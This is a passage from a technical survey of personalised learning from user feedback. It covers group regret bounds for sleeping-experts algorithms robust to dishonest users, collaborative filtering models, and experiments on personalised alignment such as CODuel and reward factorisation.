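Group regret again counts only the decisions for users in a set H, and here it compares the algorithm with the single expert that would have been best for those decisions. H might contain all the honest users, everyone who likes short answers, or only the Danish speakers who like short answers. The algorithm doesn't need H as an input, because the bound holds for every choice of H at once. The bound requires no statistical model of people's tastes, which may change from one decision to the next. Its only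 condition is that the users in H report their losses honestly.

### Why simple pooling fails

The obvious way to share data, pooling everyone's reports and running a standard algorithm on them, can let a minority of manipulators impose a worse rule on honest users. Suppose honest users have a loss of 0.1 per decision under rule A and 0.3 under rule B. Manipulators who profit from B report a loss of 1 for A and 0 for B. Once they send more than a sixth of all reports, B has the lower average loss, so the algorithm chooses B for everyone. Over 20 decisions, each honest user loses 4 more than under A.

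Online services try to detect manipulators by checking the age of an account or the wording of a review. Christiano sees no reason to expect the services to win this arms race, since manipulators can build accounts that look real.

Pooling can fail without any lies, too, as in the earlier example where everybody got the short answers that 60% of users wanted.

### Experts that advise only some users

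A standard way to handle such differences is to use *specialists*, also called sleeping experts, which are strategies that give advice on only some decisions. A learner can do nearly as well as each specialist on the decisions where that specialist is active. We could therefore make a copy of every expert for every possible set of users and activate each copy only for users in its set.

Regret depends on the logarithm of the number of strategies, so even M × 2^N copies would add only about 0.7 (ln 2) per user to that logarithm. But no computer could run them all, because with a million users the number of copies has more than 300,000 digits.

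Christiano keeps the M original experts and learns, for each one, which users it should advise. Every expert has a weight that applies to all users. It also has a *participation* value for each user, between 0 and 1, which starts at ½ in the simple version. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. When a user arrives, multiply each expert's weight by its participation for that user. Draw an expert with probability proportional to the result, and follow it.
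2. Get the user's report of what every expert would have lost.
3. If an expert would have done better than the algorithm did on average, raise its participation for this user. If it would have done worse, lower it.
4. Change the expert's shared weight in the same direction, but by less if its participation was low.

Suppose the two experts are "always short" and "always detailed", with equal weights. Each update multiplies a weight by 1 + 0.5 × (average loss − own loss). Ann arrives first, is equally likely to get either kind of answer, and reports that a detailed one was right. The probability of a detailed answer is now 62% for Ann and 56% for everyone else.

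Ben arrives next and reports that he wanted a short answer. This makes the shared weights almost equal again, but Ann's participation values don't change. She still has a 56% chance of a detailed answer on her next visit, while a new user has an even chance of either kind.

### Why the guarantee holds

An expert's *advantage* on a decision is the algorithm's expected loss minus the expert's loss. The regret of H against an expert is the expert's total advantage on H's decisions, which Christiano bounds with two lemmas.

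The first compares the participation values with an ideal in which the expert advises exactly the users in H:

advantage on H's decisions ≤ advantage on all decisions, weighted by participation + order √(TN)

For each user, a small learner decides whether the expert takes part. It does almost as well as the better of "always" and "never". The proof compares the learner with "always" for users in H and with "never" for everyone else. If each user makes k = T/N decisions, this adds about √k to the regret per user, or N√k = √(TN) in total.

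The second lemma says that no expert can beat the algorithm by much while taking part:

advantage on all decisions, weighted by participation ≤ order √(T ln M)

If an expert kept having lower loss than the algorithm, its weight would grow until the algorithm mostly followed it. When an expert is inactive, the algorithm assigns it the average loss of the active experts, which leaves its weight unchanged.

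Together, the two imply that the regret of H is at most of order √(TN) + √(T ln M). This bound holds however misleading the reports from outside H are, because the proof compares the expert with "never" for those users and they contribute nothing to the total.

This first bound is poor for small groups. With k = 20 and a million users, it is about 5 per member for a group of 90% of users and about 45 per member for a group of 10%, which is more than any user can lose. Two refinements improve it.

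For users outside H, an expert can do better than the algorithm half the time and worse half the time. The gains and losses cancel out, so they give no reason to stop the expert from advising these users, but its weight still shrinks. A gain followed by a loss multiplies the weight by (1 + ε)(1 − ε) = 1 − ε². With ε = 0.1, a thousand such pairs remove more than 99.99% of the weight, so the expert has little left when someone from H arrives. The full algorithm therefore adds a small penalty for swings when it sets the expert's participation.

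A starting participation of ½ amounts to a guess that an expert suits half of all users. The full algorithm's other refinement is to try many starting values for each expert and favour those that work.

### What each user pays

Let α be the share of all users who belong to H, and suppose that everyone makes k decisions. For the full algorithm, Christiano proves that the average regret per member of H is of order

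√(k · (ln M / |H| + c(α)))

where c(α) is ln(1/α) for groups smaller than half of all users and (1 − α) · ln(1/(1 − α)) for larger ones. The first term is the cost of finding the best expert, which the members share. The second is the cost of finding out who the members are.

As calculated earlier, a user who learns alone has regret of about 11.8 for k = 20 and M = 1,000. With a million users, and constants and lower-order terms left out, groups compare as follows:

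| Share of users in the group | Regret per member if the algorithm knows the group | Regret per member if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 6.8 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 9.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 11.8 |

Sharing data removes more than four fifths of the regret that members of a large majority would have if they learned alone. The benefit shrinks with the size of the group and disappears for groups that make up 0.1% of users, because finding a user's group among 1,000 groups of that size is as hard as finding the user's rule among 1,000 rules.

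The lower-order term also matters for small groups, because it is of order √(T ln ln T) for the whole group, whatever the group's size. With 20 million decisions, the term is about 7,500, which adds less than 0.1 per member for a group of 100,000 but 7.5 for a group of 1,000. A single user's bound would be in the thousands.

A version in Christiano's dissertation avoids this term if the designer chooses in advance what size of group to favour. Even when set for groups of one, its bound is about 21, compared with 11.8 for learning alone, so a group of one gains nothing. To protect unusual users, a designer could run a separate learner for each person beside the shared algorithm and let a third learner choose between the two. That would add √(20 ln 2), or about 3.7, to everyone's bound, so a user with unique tastes would have a bound of about 15.5 and a member of the 90% group about 5.8.

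The figures in the table are averages over a group, so some members may do worse than others, but those who do also form a group with its own bound. Under the total bound from the earlier example, the assistant could give 588 people nothing but wrong answers. Here, with all constants set to 1, any group of 10,000 people averages at most about 10 errors per person. The guarantee is vacuous for groups below a certain size, a little under 1,000 people, so a group of 588 could still get nothing but wrong answers.

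### Why members of a small group pay more

Suppose there are ten groups of equal size, and the algorithm already knows who belongs to each group and which rule suits it. When a new user arrives, other people's reports don't show which of the ten rules is right for this user. The algorithm has to learn that from the user's own losses, which is an ordinary problem with ten experts and leads to regret of about √(20 ln 10), or 6.8. Christiano uses this argument to show that the bound for small groups can't be improved in general.

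If 90% of users belong to one group, a new user probably does too, so the algorithm can start with the majority's rule and only needs to find the exceptions.

He also compares the algorithm with the best way of splitting users into m groups and giving each group its own expert. Total regret against this standard is of order

√(T · (m ln M + N ln m))

The expression in brackets has the same two parts as the Bayesian bound for types. With 16 groups, the regret bound is about 7.4 per user. The Bayesian bound was 4 errors, but it required truthful users and a perfect hypothesis for each one.

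A system can learn which group a user belongs to faster by asking questions chosen for that purpose than by observing ordinary use. *A Theoretical Analysis of Query Selection for Collaborative Filtering* (Dasgupta, Lee and Long, 2002) studies how to find the expert whose tastes match a user's by asking about the user's likes and dislikes. If the best possible strategy needs at most b questions to identify one of F experts, the paper's simple algorithm needs at most b(ln(F/b) + 1) + 1. With 16 experts and b = 4, the algorithm needs at most 10 questions.

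### Liars and fake accounts

The table also shows how much harm dishonest users can do. If a tenth of all accounts are dishonest and the honest users have similar tastes, the bound on each honest user's loss is about 2.1. If manipulators create nine fake accounts for every honest one, the bound rises to 6.8, which is still better than learning alone.

Christiano points out that the harm to honest users depends on the number of dishonest accounts, so flooding the system with reports from the same few accounts doesn't increase it. However, new accounts are often free. He suggests charging every user an entry fee and redistributing the money so that extra manipulators do honest users no net harm, but leaves open how to do this.

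Christiano takes dishonesty as given and limits its effects, while others try to give participants a reason to be honest. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* considers firms that pool data while competing for the same customers. It shows that, for a natural class of strategies, rational firms distort their contributions so much that nobody learns, and it proposes mechanisms that restore honest reporting. *Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior* uses penalties to deter participants from leaving the exploration to others.

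### Using friendships

Sometimes the system has information about how users are connected. Honest people may mostly have honest friends, even if manipulators run a large share of all accounts. Christiano represents these connections as a graph in which every user has d friends. Let α_E be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of friends has exactly one member in H.

The graph changes how the algorithm sets participation. In the basic version, whether an expert advises Ann depends only on how it has done for Ann. Now it also depends on how the expert has done for Ann's friends, because the algorithm favours ways of dividing up the users that keep friends together. For every pair of users, it tracks how likely they are to belong on the same side. If most users belong to H, average regret per member is of order

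√(k · (α_E + ln d / d))

Christiano says the graph bound is meaningful even when each user makes only one decision. His introduction gives only the α_E part of the bound. With α_E = 0.01, that part allows a loss of about 0.1 on a single decision. The dissertation's bound without the graph allows a loss of 0.32 if 10% of users are outside the group.

The second term can cancel out much of this gain:

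| Friends per user | Bound for 1 decision | Bound for 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| No graph, 10% outside the group | 0.32 | 1.4 |

With only 20 friends each, users would have a better guarantee without the graph. A term of 1/d is unavoidable, because if users form separate circles of d friends and only one person in each circle ever uses the system, the friends have no experience to contribute. Christiano knows of no reason why the extra factor of ln d should be necessary.

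The graph also has to be relevant to the question. Friends may be alike in honesty but want answers of different lengths. If friendships are unrelated to group membership, the graph doesn't improve the bound. The algorithm also needs a lot of computation, because a million users form about 500 billion pairs and it keeps a separate set of estimates for each expert. Even the basic version stores a value for each combination of expert and user, which is a billion values in our example.

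### The feedback that all this requires

The basic model assumes that each rule's loss is known after every decision. In our running example, one truthful reply is enough to work out these losses, because it shows which kind of answer was right. But our assistant gets a reply after only one decision in a hundred.

It could correct for the missing replies as in label-efficient prediction, but this makes the estimates noisier and multiplies the regret bounds by roughly √(1/q), or 10 here. The regret bound for finding the best rule for a known group of 90% rises from 0.01 to 0.12, which is still negligible. The bound for finding out who belongs to the group rises from 2.1 to 21, which is vacuous for someone with 20 requests. As in the Bayesian case, pooling data makes up for scarce replies when learning what a group wants, but not when learning who is in it.

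Friendships could provide evidence about users who never reply. A user with 200 friends has about 36 who have answered at least once. If friends share tastes, the assistant can learn from those replies before asking the user anything.

The 2016 paper leaves open the bandit case, in which users report only on the option they got. Christiano extends the group guarantee to this case in the dissertation, with regret that grows with the square root of the number of options, which is a modest increase for two kinds of answer.

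He proves that no algorithm can give a useful guarantee of this sort when there are many options. Suppose there are 40 options and each user makes 20 decisions. Nobody can try more than half the options, so at least half of the users never try some particular option. In the hard case, an option is equally likely to be good or bad the first time a user tries it, and going back to it is always bad. About half of the users who never tried the neglected option would have found it good every time. These users form a group with that option as its best choice, yet they can expect a bad result on about half of their decisions or more.

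### Earlier methods with few questions per user

Researchers had found ways to share exploration between users before Christiano, but under stronger assumptions. In *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2005) consider users who choose between products whose quality may vary over time. A constant fraction of the users are honest, and these honest users fall into coalitions whose members perceive the same expected quality when they try the same product at the same time. The average regret per honest user falls to an arbitrarily small constant after a time that grows as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

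In Awerbuch and Kleinberg's method, each user learns to rely either on a good product or on one other user, who may rely on somebody else. Christiano objects to the assumption about coalitions because a dishonest merchant can treat two similar customers differently. His own bounds for this problem are weaker, but the example with the neglected option shows that the stronger bounds need an assumption of this kind. Awerbuch and Kleinberg's result also applies only to the average over honest users, so a few of them could still do badly.

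*Tell Me Who I Am* (Alon, Awerbuch and colleagues, 2008) comes closer to a guarantee for each person. In its model, n users each have a fixed yes-or-no opinion on each of m objects. A user learns their opinion of an object only by trying it, which counts as one question, and everyone posts their results on a public board. The aim is for each user to get a nearly correct list of their own opinions on all m objects.

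The simplest case is a group that makes up a share α of all users and agrees on everything. The method randomly splits the users in half and the objects in half. Each half of the users works out its opinions on its own half of the objects, splitting again in the same way until the problem is small enough to try every object. For the remaining objects, each user considers any list of opinions that at least a share α/2 of the other half of the users arrived at, which gives at most 2/α candidates. The user tries an object on which two candidates disagree, drops those that were wrong, and repeats this until one list remains.

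With n users and n objects, each person answers on the order of ln n / α questions, and the whole list is correct with high probability. For a million users, a million objects and a group of half the users (α = 1/2), this is about 28 questions, ignoring constant factors. That is few for a million objects, but still more than the number of requests each of our users makes.

It becomes much more expensive when tastes are merely similar. If any two members of the group disagree on at most D objects, every member's list has at most order D/α errors, after a number of questions of order

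⌈m/n⌉ · (log n)^3.5 / α²

For the same million users, this is about 39,000 questions per user in a group of half of them. In a group of 10%, it is about 980,000, almost as many as trying all million objects. Alon and colleagues say that users with esoteric tastes get worse recommendations.

Gilbert, Malakouti Rad and colleagues improve on this in *Collaborative Scoring with Dishonest Participants*. Suppose each user can answer about B questions. To cover n objects between them, users must work in groups of at least n/B. For a given user, let D be the greatest disagreement within the most similar group of that size around them. In the worst case, no method that asks each user B questions can guarantee fewer than about D/4 errors for that user. Their method keeps the errors within a constant factor of D, but the number of questions per user rises to B times a power of log n.

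It also tolerates up to n/(3B) dishonest users. For a million users and B = 20, each group has at least 50,000 members and at most 16,667 users may be dishonest, or 1.7%. The limit is this low because the method decides each group's opinion of an object by a majority vote among a few randomly chosen members, and the dishonest users could all be in one group. Christiano's algorithm has no such limit because it checks every expert against each user's own reports.

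In return, the methods of Alon and Gilbert and their colleagues limit the errors of every member of a group, while Christiano limits the group's average. But these methods count errors only in the finished list and leave out what users lose by trying things they dislike along the way. They also require opinions that never change. Carmel and Patt-Shamir, in *Comparison-based interactive collaborative filtering*, replace the yes-or-no questions with choices between two objects.

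## What shared structure among users buys

Christiano's algorithm makes no assumption about how users resemble each other, so its guarantee for a small group may be no better than if the system had learned about each member separately. A system can do better if users resemble one another in some simple way, such as falling into a few types, or judging answers by the same few qualities and disagreeing only about how much each one matters. How much this helps someone who makes 20 requests depends on what the system still has to learn from that person.

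### Types of users and types of items

*Collaborative filtering* predicts what a user will like from other people's ratings, without descriptions of the users or items. *Regret Bounds and Regimes of Optimality for User-User and Item-Item Collaborative Filtering* (Bresler and Karzand, 2019) analyses a model in which N users each get one recommendation at every step, never the same item twice, and say whether they like it. Users fall into m types, and users of the same type agree about every item. Items fall into g types, and a user who likes one item of a type likes them all. Each user type likes each item type with probability ½, so half of random recommendations fail. Regret again counts the disliked recommendations per user.

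The *cold-start time* measures how long users have to wait for useful recommendations. For a chosen level γ,

coldstart(γ) = min {T : regret(T)/T ≤ γ}

This is the first time at which the share of disliked recommendations, counted from the start, has fallen to γ.

One of their algorithms relies on similar users. It shows everybody the same r random items, where r is 2 log₂(N m²) rounded up, and puts users who agree on all of them in one group. From then on, users get items that someone in their group has liked. They try a new random item only when they have used up that list. If there are enough item types, then for T > r

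regret(T) ≤ r/2 + (2m + 2)T/N + 2

With a million users and 16 types, r is 56. After 1,000 recommendations the regret bound is about 30, of which 28 comes from the first 56 recommendations. For γ = ¼, the bound gives a cold-start time of 120 recommendations. A user who leaves after 20 recommendations gets only random items and dislikes about 10 of them.

The wait is this long because the algorithm is designed to group every user correctly with probability at least 1 − 1/N. Two types agree on s unrelated items with probability 2^(−s), so after eight items the chance that a given type matches at least one of the other 15 is below 6%. An algorithm that stopped at eight items would cut the dislikes over 20 recommendations to roughly five. But because all members of a type give the same ratings, any mistake would affect the entire type.

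Bresler and Karzand prove that when items have no useful structure, any algorithm's recommendations stay close to random for a time of order log m. In their simulations, adding users did not shorten this cold start, but it did lower the regret afterward.

The regret bound is an average, but within each correctly formed group the algorithm spreads the dislikes evenly. A member who has tried and disliked a new item has one more liked item left on the list than a member who hasn't, so they won't have to experiment again until the others have caught up. After the cold start, any two members' dislike counts differ by at most one.

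Members of small groups still do worse. In a group of ten, roughly one recommendation in eleven fails after the cold start. For a user with unique tastes, one in two fails, the same rate as random recommendations. This problem does not appear in the model because it assumes all user types are equally likely.

### Structure in the items

Bresler and Karzand's other algorithm groups items instead of users. To find out whether two items are similar, it collects ratings of both from randomly chosen users. Each user then tries one item from each of several groups, and the algorithm recommends more items from the groups they like.

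Here a large population does shorten the cold start, because users share the work of grouping the items. The time is at most of order g/N, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant number of poor recommendations at the start. With 1,000 item types and a million users, the grouping takes up far less than one recommendation per user. The regret bound that follows is of order

log T + √(T · g · log(Ng) / N)

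which is about 5 for 20 recommendations, ignoring constants. The algorithm has to leave most item types alone to achieve this. If it tried to learn everyone's opinion of every type, each user would have to try 1,000 items.

This result is much better for people with rare tastes, since it holds even if no two users agree. It only requires that items which are alike for one user are alike for everyone. A user who likes very few types of item would still take longer to find one, but the model also excludes such users by assuming that people like about half of the types.

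### When the types are already known

A *latent bandit* starts with a description of each user type, usually from earlier data, and only has to work out which type the current user is. Puech and colleagues trace the idea to Maillard and Mannor in 2014. They also cite 2020 work by Hong and others that allows the descriptions to be uncertain.

Such a system has already learned everything it can from other users, so its only remaining regret comes from identifying the current user. In the earlier example with 16 types, that regret alone made the bound vacuous at a query rate of 1%.

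### Shared features and personal weights

Real users rarely fall into neat types. A more flexible assumption is that everybody judges answers by the same J features, such as length or formality, but gives them different weights. The utility of answer a to request x for user i is then

uᵢ(x, a) = λᵢ₁ φ₁(x, a) + … + λᵢⱼ φⱼ(x, a), with the last subscript j equal to J

Here the φs are features shared by all users, and the λs are the user's weights on those features. The system can learn the features from all users together, so it only needs to learn J weights for a new user.

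In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks when a system can learn both the features and the weights with bounded regret, meaning that total regret never exceeds some constant however long the system runs. In each round, a random user from a fixed, finite set makes a request. The system draws two or more answers, favouring those with high estimated utility but never ruling any out. The user picks one according to the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to larger sets, and the system refits all the features and weights to every choice so far. Regret is the loss from giving the answer that currently looks best, averaged over users and requests.

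The result depends on *user diversity*, which means that any error about the shared features large enough to change some user's best answer must also show up in users' choices. Suppose everyone cares equally about warmth and humour. Their choices reveal how much they like the two together, but the system can't tell which feature is which. A few users who like warmth and dislike jokes would let it tell them apart. Users are diverse enough if their weights span all J dimensions, so that there is no combination of features that everybody ignores. With ten features, this requires at least ten users.

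Kang proves that regret is bounded when the diversity condition holds. The proof assumes that the best answer to every request beats all others by a fixed margin, so an estimate either gets every best answer right or causes at least some minimum average loss. Estimates that cause a loss also predict users' choices measurably worse. Since every answer keeps some chance of appearing, evidence against these estimates keeps accumulating, and the probability that one of them still fits best falls exponentially. The expected losses therefore add up to a finite number, like a geometric series. Kang's other main theorem is that regret grows at least as fast as log T for every learner in a broad class when the condition fails.

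However, the failure case seems impossible under Kang's assumptions. Besides the fixed margin, Kang assumes that the set of hypotheses is compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and includes its own limits. Two hypotheses that recommend different answers, each by at least the margin, must differ by at least that margin in some utility. Compactness then prevents such pairs from becoming ever harder to tell apart, so diversity can't fail. Kang's theorem for data collected in advance proves essentially this, without assuming diversity. The amount of diversity still matters, because the constant is larger when a population has little of it.

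### What a bounded total means for one user

The constant matters most to a user who makes only 20 requests, and it can be enormous. Suppose ten users make 20 requests each, and each user wants either short or detailed answers. If β = 1, the system already knows the features, and the exploration setting is typical, Kang's formula bounds the total regret over those 200 requests at about 320 million.

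The formula gets worse as the number of users grows, because a hypothesis that is wrong about only one user makes worse predictions only in that user's rounds. Those are a tenth of all rounds with ten users, and a millionth with a million. The regret measure has the same weakness, since a user who accounts for one request in a million adds at most a millionth to the average loss, even if every answer they get is wrong.

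In principle, a bound on total regret also bounds each user's regret, since no decision here has negative regret. But the theorem relies on the same users returning until the system has learned their weights. It doesn't cover a user who arrives later, whose weights the system would have to learn from scratch.

Kang's simulation shows how long the learning can take. It ran for 400,000 rounds with ten users and ten features, or about 40,000 rounds per user. In three runs with different exploration settings, regret flattened as the theorem predicts. But the system made its last mistake after about 103,000 rounds in one run and 380,000 in another. Substantial losses occurred in 1.5% to 1.9% of rounds, or between 590 and 750 rounds per user.

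*Online Learning with Diverse User Preferences* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for an easier problem. The learner sees each user's weights before it chooses an option, and only the options' features are unknown. After each choice, it observes all the features of the option it chose. Total regret stays below a constant if every option is best for some users, and otherwise grows with log T.

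The learner regularly chooses a useful option for the people who benefit from it, so it learns about that option without making anyone worse off. To learn about an option that suits nobody, it has to give some user a worse option, and it must do this again occasionally in case its early estimate was wrong.

In this setting, the average user benefits greatly when the total number of wrong answers is bounded. Suppose our assistant knew each user's type on arrival and had to learn only which kind of answer suits each type. The constant in Gan and colleagues' proof would then be about 16,400 wrong answers, however many requests came in. Among a million users, that is 0.016 each. The figure is 9.1 each in the running example with equally common types, where the assistant knows what each type wants but not which users belong to it.

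### A tutor that learns from earlier students

Puech and colleagues' tutor experiments are closer to the case of a user who arrives once and leaves. Their benchmark, TutorDuel, has three groups of 350 simulated students. Students in the first group follow eight hand-written profiles, such as an engineer with a deadline. In the second, each student has a different combination of traits, including preferred length and tone. The third group adds personal quirks, such as a dislike of numbered lists.

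Their method, CODuel, represents a student's taste by seven weights, one for each teaching style and one for how closely the student follows a language model's advice about which style suits the question. After each session, it does the following:

1. It fits a *mixture prior* to all completed sessions. This is a set of overlapping clusters of weights, plus the broad component for students unlike any seen before.
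2. It starts the next student from this prior and updates after every choice, shifting probability towards the clusters that explain the student's choices.
3. It picks each pair of answers by weighing the likely loss now against what the student's choice could teach it for the rest of the session.

The safeguard described earlier can switch off the learned prior. The prior is hierarchical, like the one in the 16-type example, but allows students to vary around each cluster.

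Each score below is the percentage of avoidable regret that a method removed, compared with a tutor that picks styles at random. A score of 100 would mean showing the student's two best answers to every question.

| Method | Eight profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair of styles for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| One model for all students | 17 | 31 | 33 |
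| Separate learning for each student | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best competing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best personal weights, chosen in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

The last row is a *per-user linear oracle*, which uses the same features as CODuel but is given the best weights for each student from the start. CODuel scores 54% to 57% as high as the oracle. Most of the gap comes from having only 24 choices from which to learn each student's weights. The oracle scores below 100 because seven weights can't capture everything a student likes.

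The third row, the *no-transfer ablation*, is CODuel's learner without information from earlier students. Sharing that information lowers avoidable regret by about a quarter.

The model in the second row learns from earlier students and adapts to the question, but does not use the current student's choices. Its score therefore indicates fairly well what a tutor could do for a student who never answers, as most of our assistant's users never do. On the two groups with combined traits, it did slightly better than separate learning did with 24 answers per student. On the eight profiles it did much worse, because those students differ more in the styles they prefer. For someone who never answers, other people's data may be quite useful or nearly useless, depending on how typical that person is.

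Puech and colleagues also tested whether distinct types were necessary. On the students they used to develop the method, replacing the mixture with a single broad cluster made no noticeable difference. Treating everyone as a close copy of one type raised avoidable regret by 16% on the same students and by 9% to 30% on the three test groups. The system gained mainly by learning how widely tastes vary, since sorting students into types added very little.

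### How much there is to gain

A separate simulation shows how the benefit depends on the population. It has 300 artificial users who make 20 choices each, and their utilities follow the assumed model exactly. The table gives the reduction in avoidable regret compared with learning about each user separately, for β = 4 and types with very different preferences. The second column is for a learner that knows the true distribution of tastes before the first user arrives.

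| Population | CODuel | Learner that knows the population |
|---|---|---|
| Two types | 76% | 83% |
| Four types | 57% | 64% |
| Eight types | 33% | 43% |
| Continuous spread around one average | 28% | 42% |
| No shared structure | 0% | 1% |

CODuel comes fairly close to the informed learner in most rows, although it has to learn about the population as it goes. More data about other users could therefore improve its results only a little. With eight types, even a learner that knows the population perfectly has more than half the regret of separate learning, because it still has to identify each user's type.

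The last row is a control in which users' weights have nothing useful in common. All the competing methods that share data raised avoidable regret there, by 48% to 207% compared with separate learning. CODuel did not measurably raise it, but would have raised it by 13% without its safeguard. In another control, Puech and colleagues shuffled the labels of the teaching styles separately for each student, and CODuel again stayed within 1% of separate learning.

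Short sessions reduce the benefit, but not by much. Across the simulated populations with shared structure, CODuel lowered avoidable regret by an average of 39% when users made three choices and 53% when they made 48. But the simulated users answer every time, and even three answers are 15 times as many as our assistant gets from the average user.

### Who gains

In Puech and colleagues' breakdown of results for the eight profiles, the best competing method is CoLSTIM, which learns about each student from scratch, as UserAlign does for each request.

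| Student profile | CODuel | CoLSTIM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaking the course | 29 | 25 | 4 |
| Olympiad student | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Engineer with a deadline | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Self-taught programmer | 44 | 26 | 18 |
| Lost first-year student | 55 | 44 | 11 |
| Adult returning to study | 56 | 33 | 23 |
| Teacher preparing a class | 59 | 36 | 23 |
| Humanities graduate student | 61 | 45 | 16 |

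Shared data helps every profile, but the gains range from 4 to 23 points. Students retaking the course still incur 71% of the avoidable regret after answering 24 questions. The humanities student is easy to serve because the Socratic guide style is best for that profile on 97% of questions.

Each figure is an average over 64 runs and 43 or 44 students with the same profile, so individual students could have done worse than with separate learning without the average showing it. Puech and colleagues report only averages over many students for the two groups in which every student is different.

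The benefit also depends on when a student arrives. CODuel uses separate learning for at least the first eight students because it has too few sessions to learn from. Avoidable regret was 14% to 16% lower than with separate learning over the first quarter of arrivals, and 27% to 31% lower over the last quarter. Early students' data mostly benefits later students. A bound on each user's regret would have to hold for the first student as well as the last.

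These students are all simulated by a language model, GPT-6 Luna, which reads a profile and picks the answer such a student would prefer. To check its choices, two of the authors judged 204 comparisons themselves. They agreed with each other on 70% and with the model on 74% and 73%, so the model was about as good a judge as another person. But neither author was a student of the kind described, and one had written the profiles. The same model's judgments also determined the utilities used to score the methods. CODuel still came first when a different model judged all the answers, with scores between 53 and 59.

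### Results with real users

Shenfeld and colleagues tested shared features and personal weights on people. Their method, *reward factorisation*, learns the features from comparisons by many users and then estimates a new user's weights from that user's answers. For each question, the new user compares the pair of responses for which the method's prediction is most uncertain. In tests on existing data, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

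In the human study, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of responses. The system used the first 15 choices to learn each person's weights. In the other 15 comparisons, volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is a good result for 15 answers per person, particularly because the features came from simulated users.

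However, the average doesn't show how the benefit was distributed. A rate of 67% could mean that every volunteer preferred the personalised response about two thirds of the time, or that two thirds of the volunteers always preferred it and the rest never did. In the second case, a third of the users would have been better off with the default. As with UserAlign, the win rate also doesn't measure regret.

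Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a user's true weights lie within a certain distance of the estimate. But in the version their method uses, that distance can grow exponentially with the number of features. With six features, the exponential factor alone is about 400. They give no bound on how much a user loses, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

They also compared reward factorisation with asking people what they want, using data from a survey of users around the world and a language model as the judge. Responses based on participants' own written instructions beat the standard response 62% of the time. Reward factorisation reached 77% after five comparisons and 80% after ten. Five comparisons may therefore be more informative than a user's own description, though here too a language model stood in for the users.

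### When personalisation doesn't help

According to Kang, *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that methods without personalisation often match or beat personalised ones, both at predicting preferences and in the quality of the final answers. Kang suggests that a lack of user diversity may explain this. But diversity affects whether a system can learn the shared features, and even a system that has learned them perfectly can have too few answers from a particular user to learn that user's preferences.

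*One Adapts to Any* (2026) presents a way to adapt a reward model to individual users, and warns that a model based on one person's limited feedback may overfit. It can then exaggerate that person's preferences or reward superficial features of the answers they chose. For example, if somebody picks the shorter answer twice because the longer ones contained mistakes, the system may learn to favor short answers for them every time. Relying more on the population reduces this risk but serves users with rare tastes less well.

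Larger models don't reliably solve the problem either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models predict which of two answers suits a particular user. In its April 2026 results, no model exceeded 76% accuracy in any of the three subject areas, while a reference system came close to 100%. One model family did worse in all three areas at 20 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

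Even accurate predictions may not produce better answers. Training a separate chatbot for each user is usually too expensive, so a service may use a reward model to steer a shared chatbot as it writes. The reward model must then score unfinished sentences, but its accuracy score measures only how well it ranks complete answers. In tests on three datasets, *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* found that this accuracy score was a very poor guide to which reward model would work best for steering. A bound on prediction error would therefore not be enough to limit a user's regret, which depends on the answers the chatbot writes.
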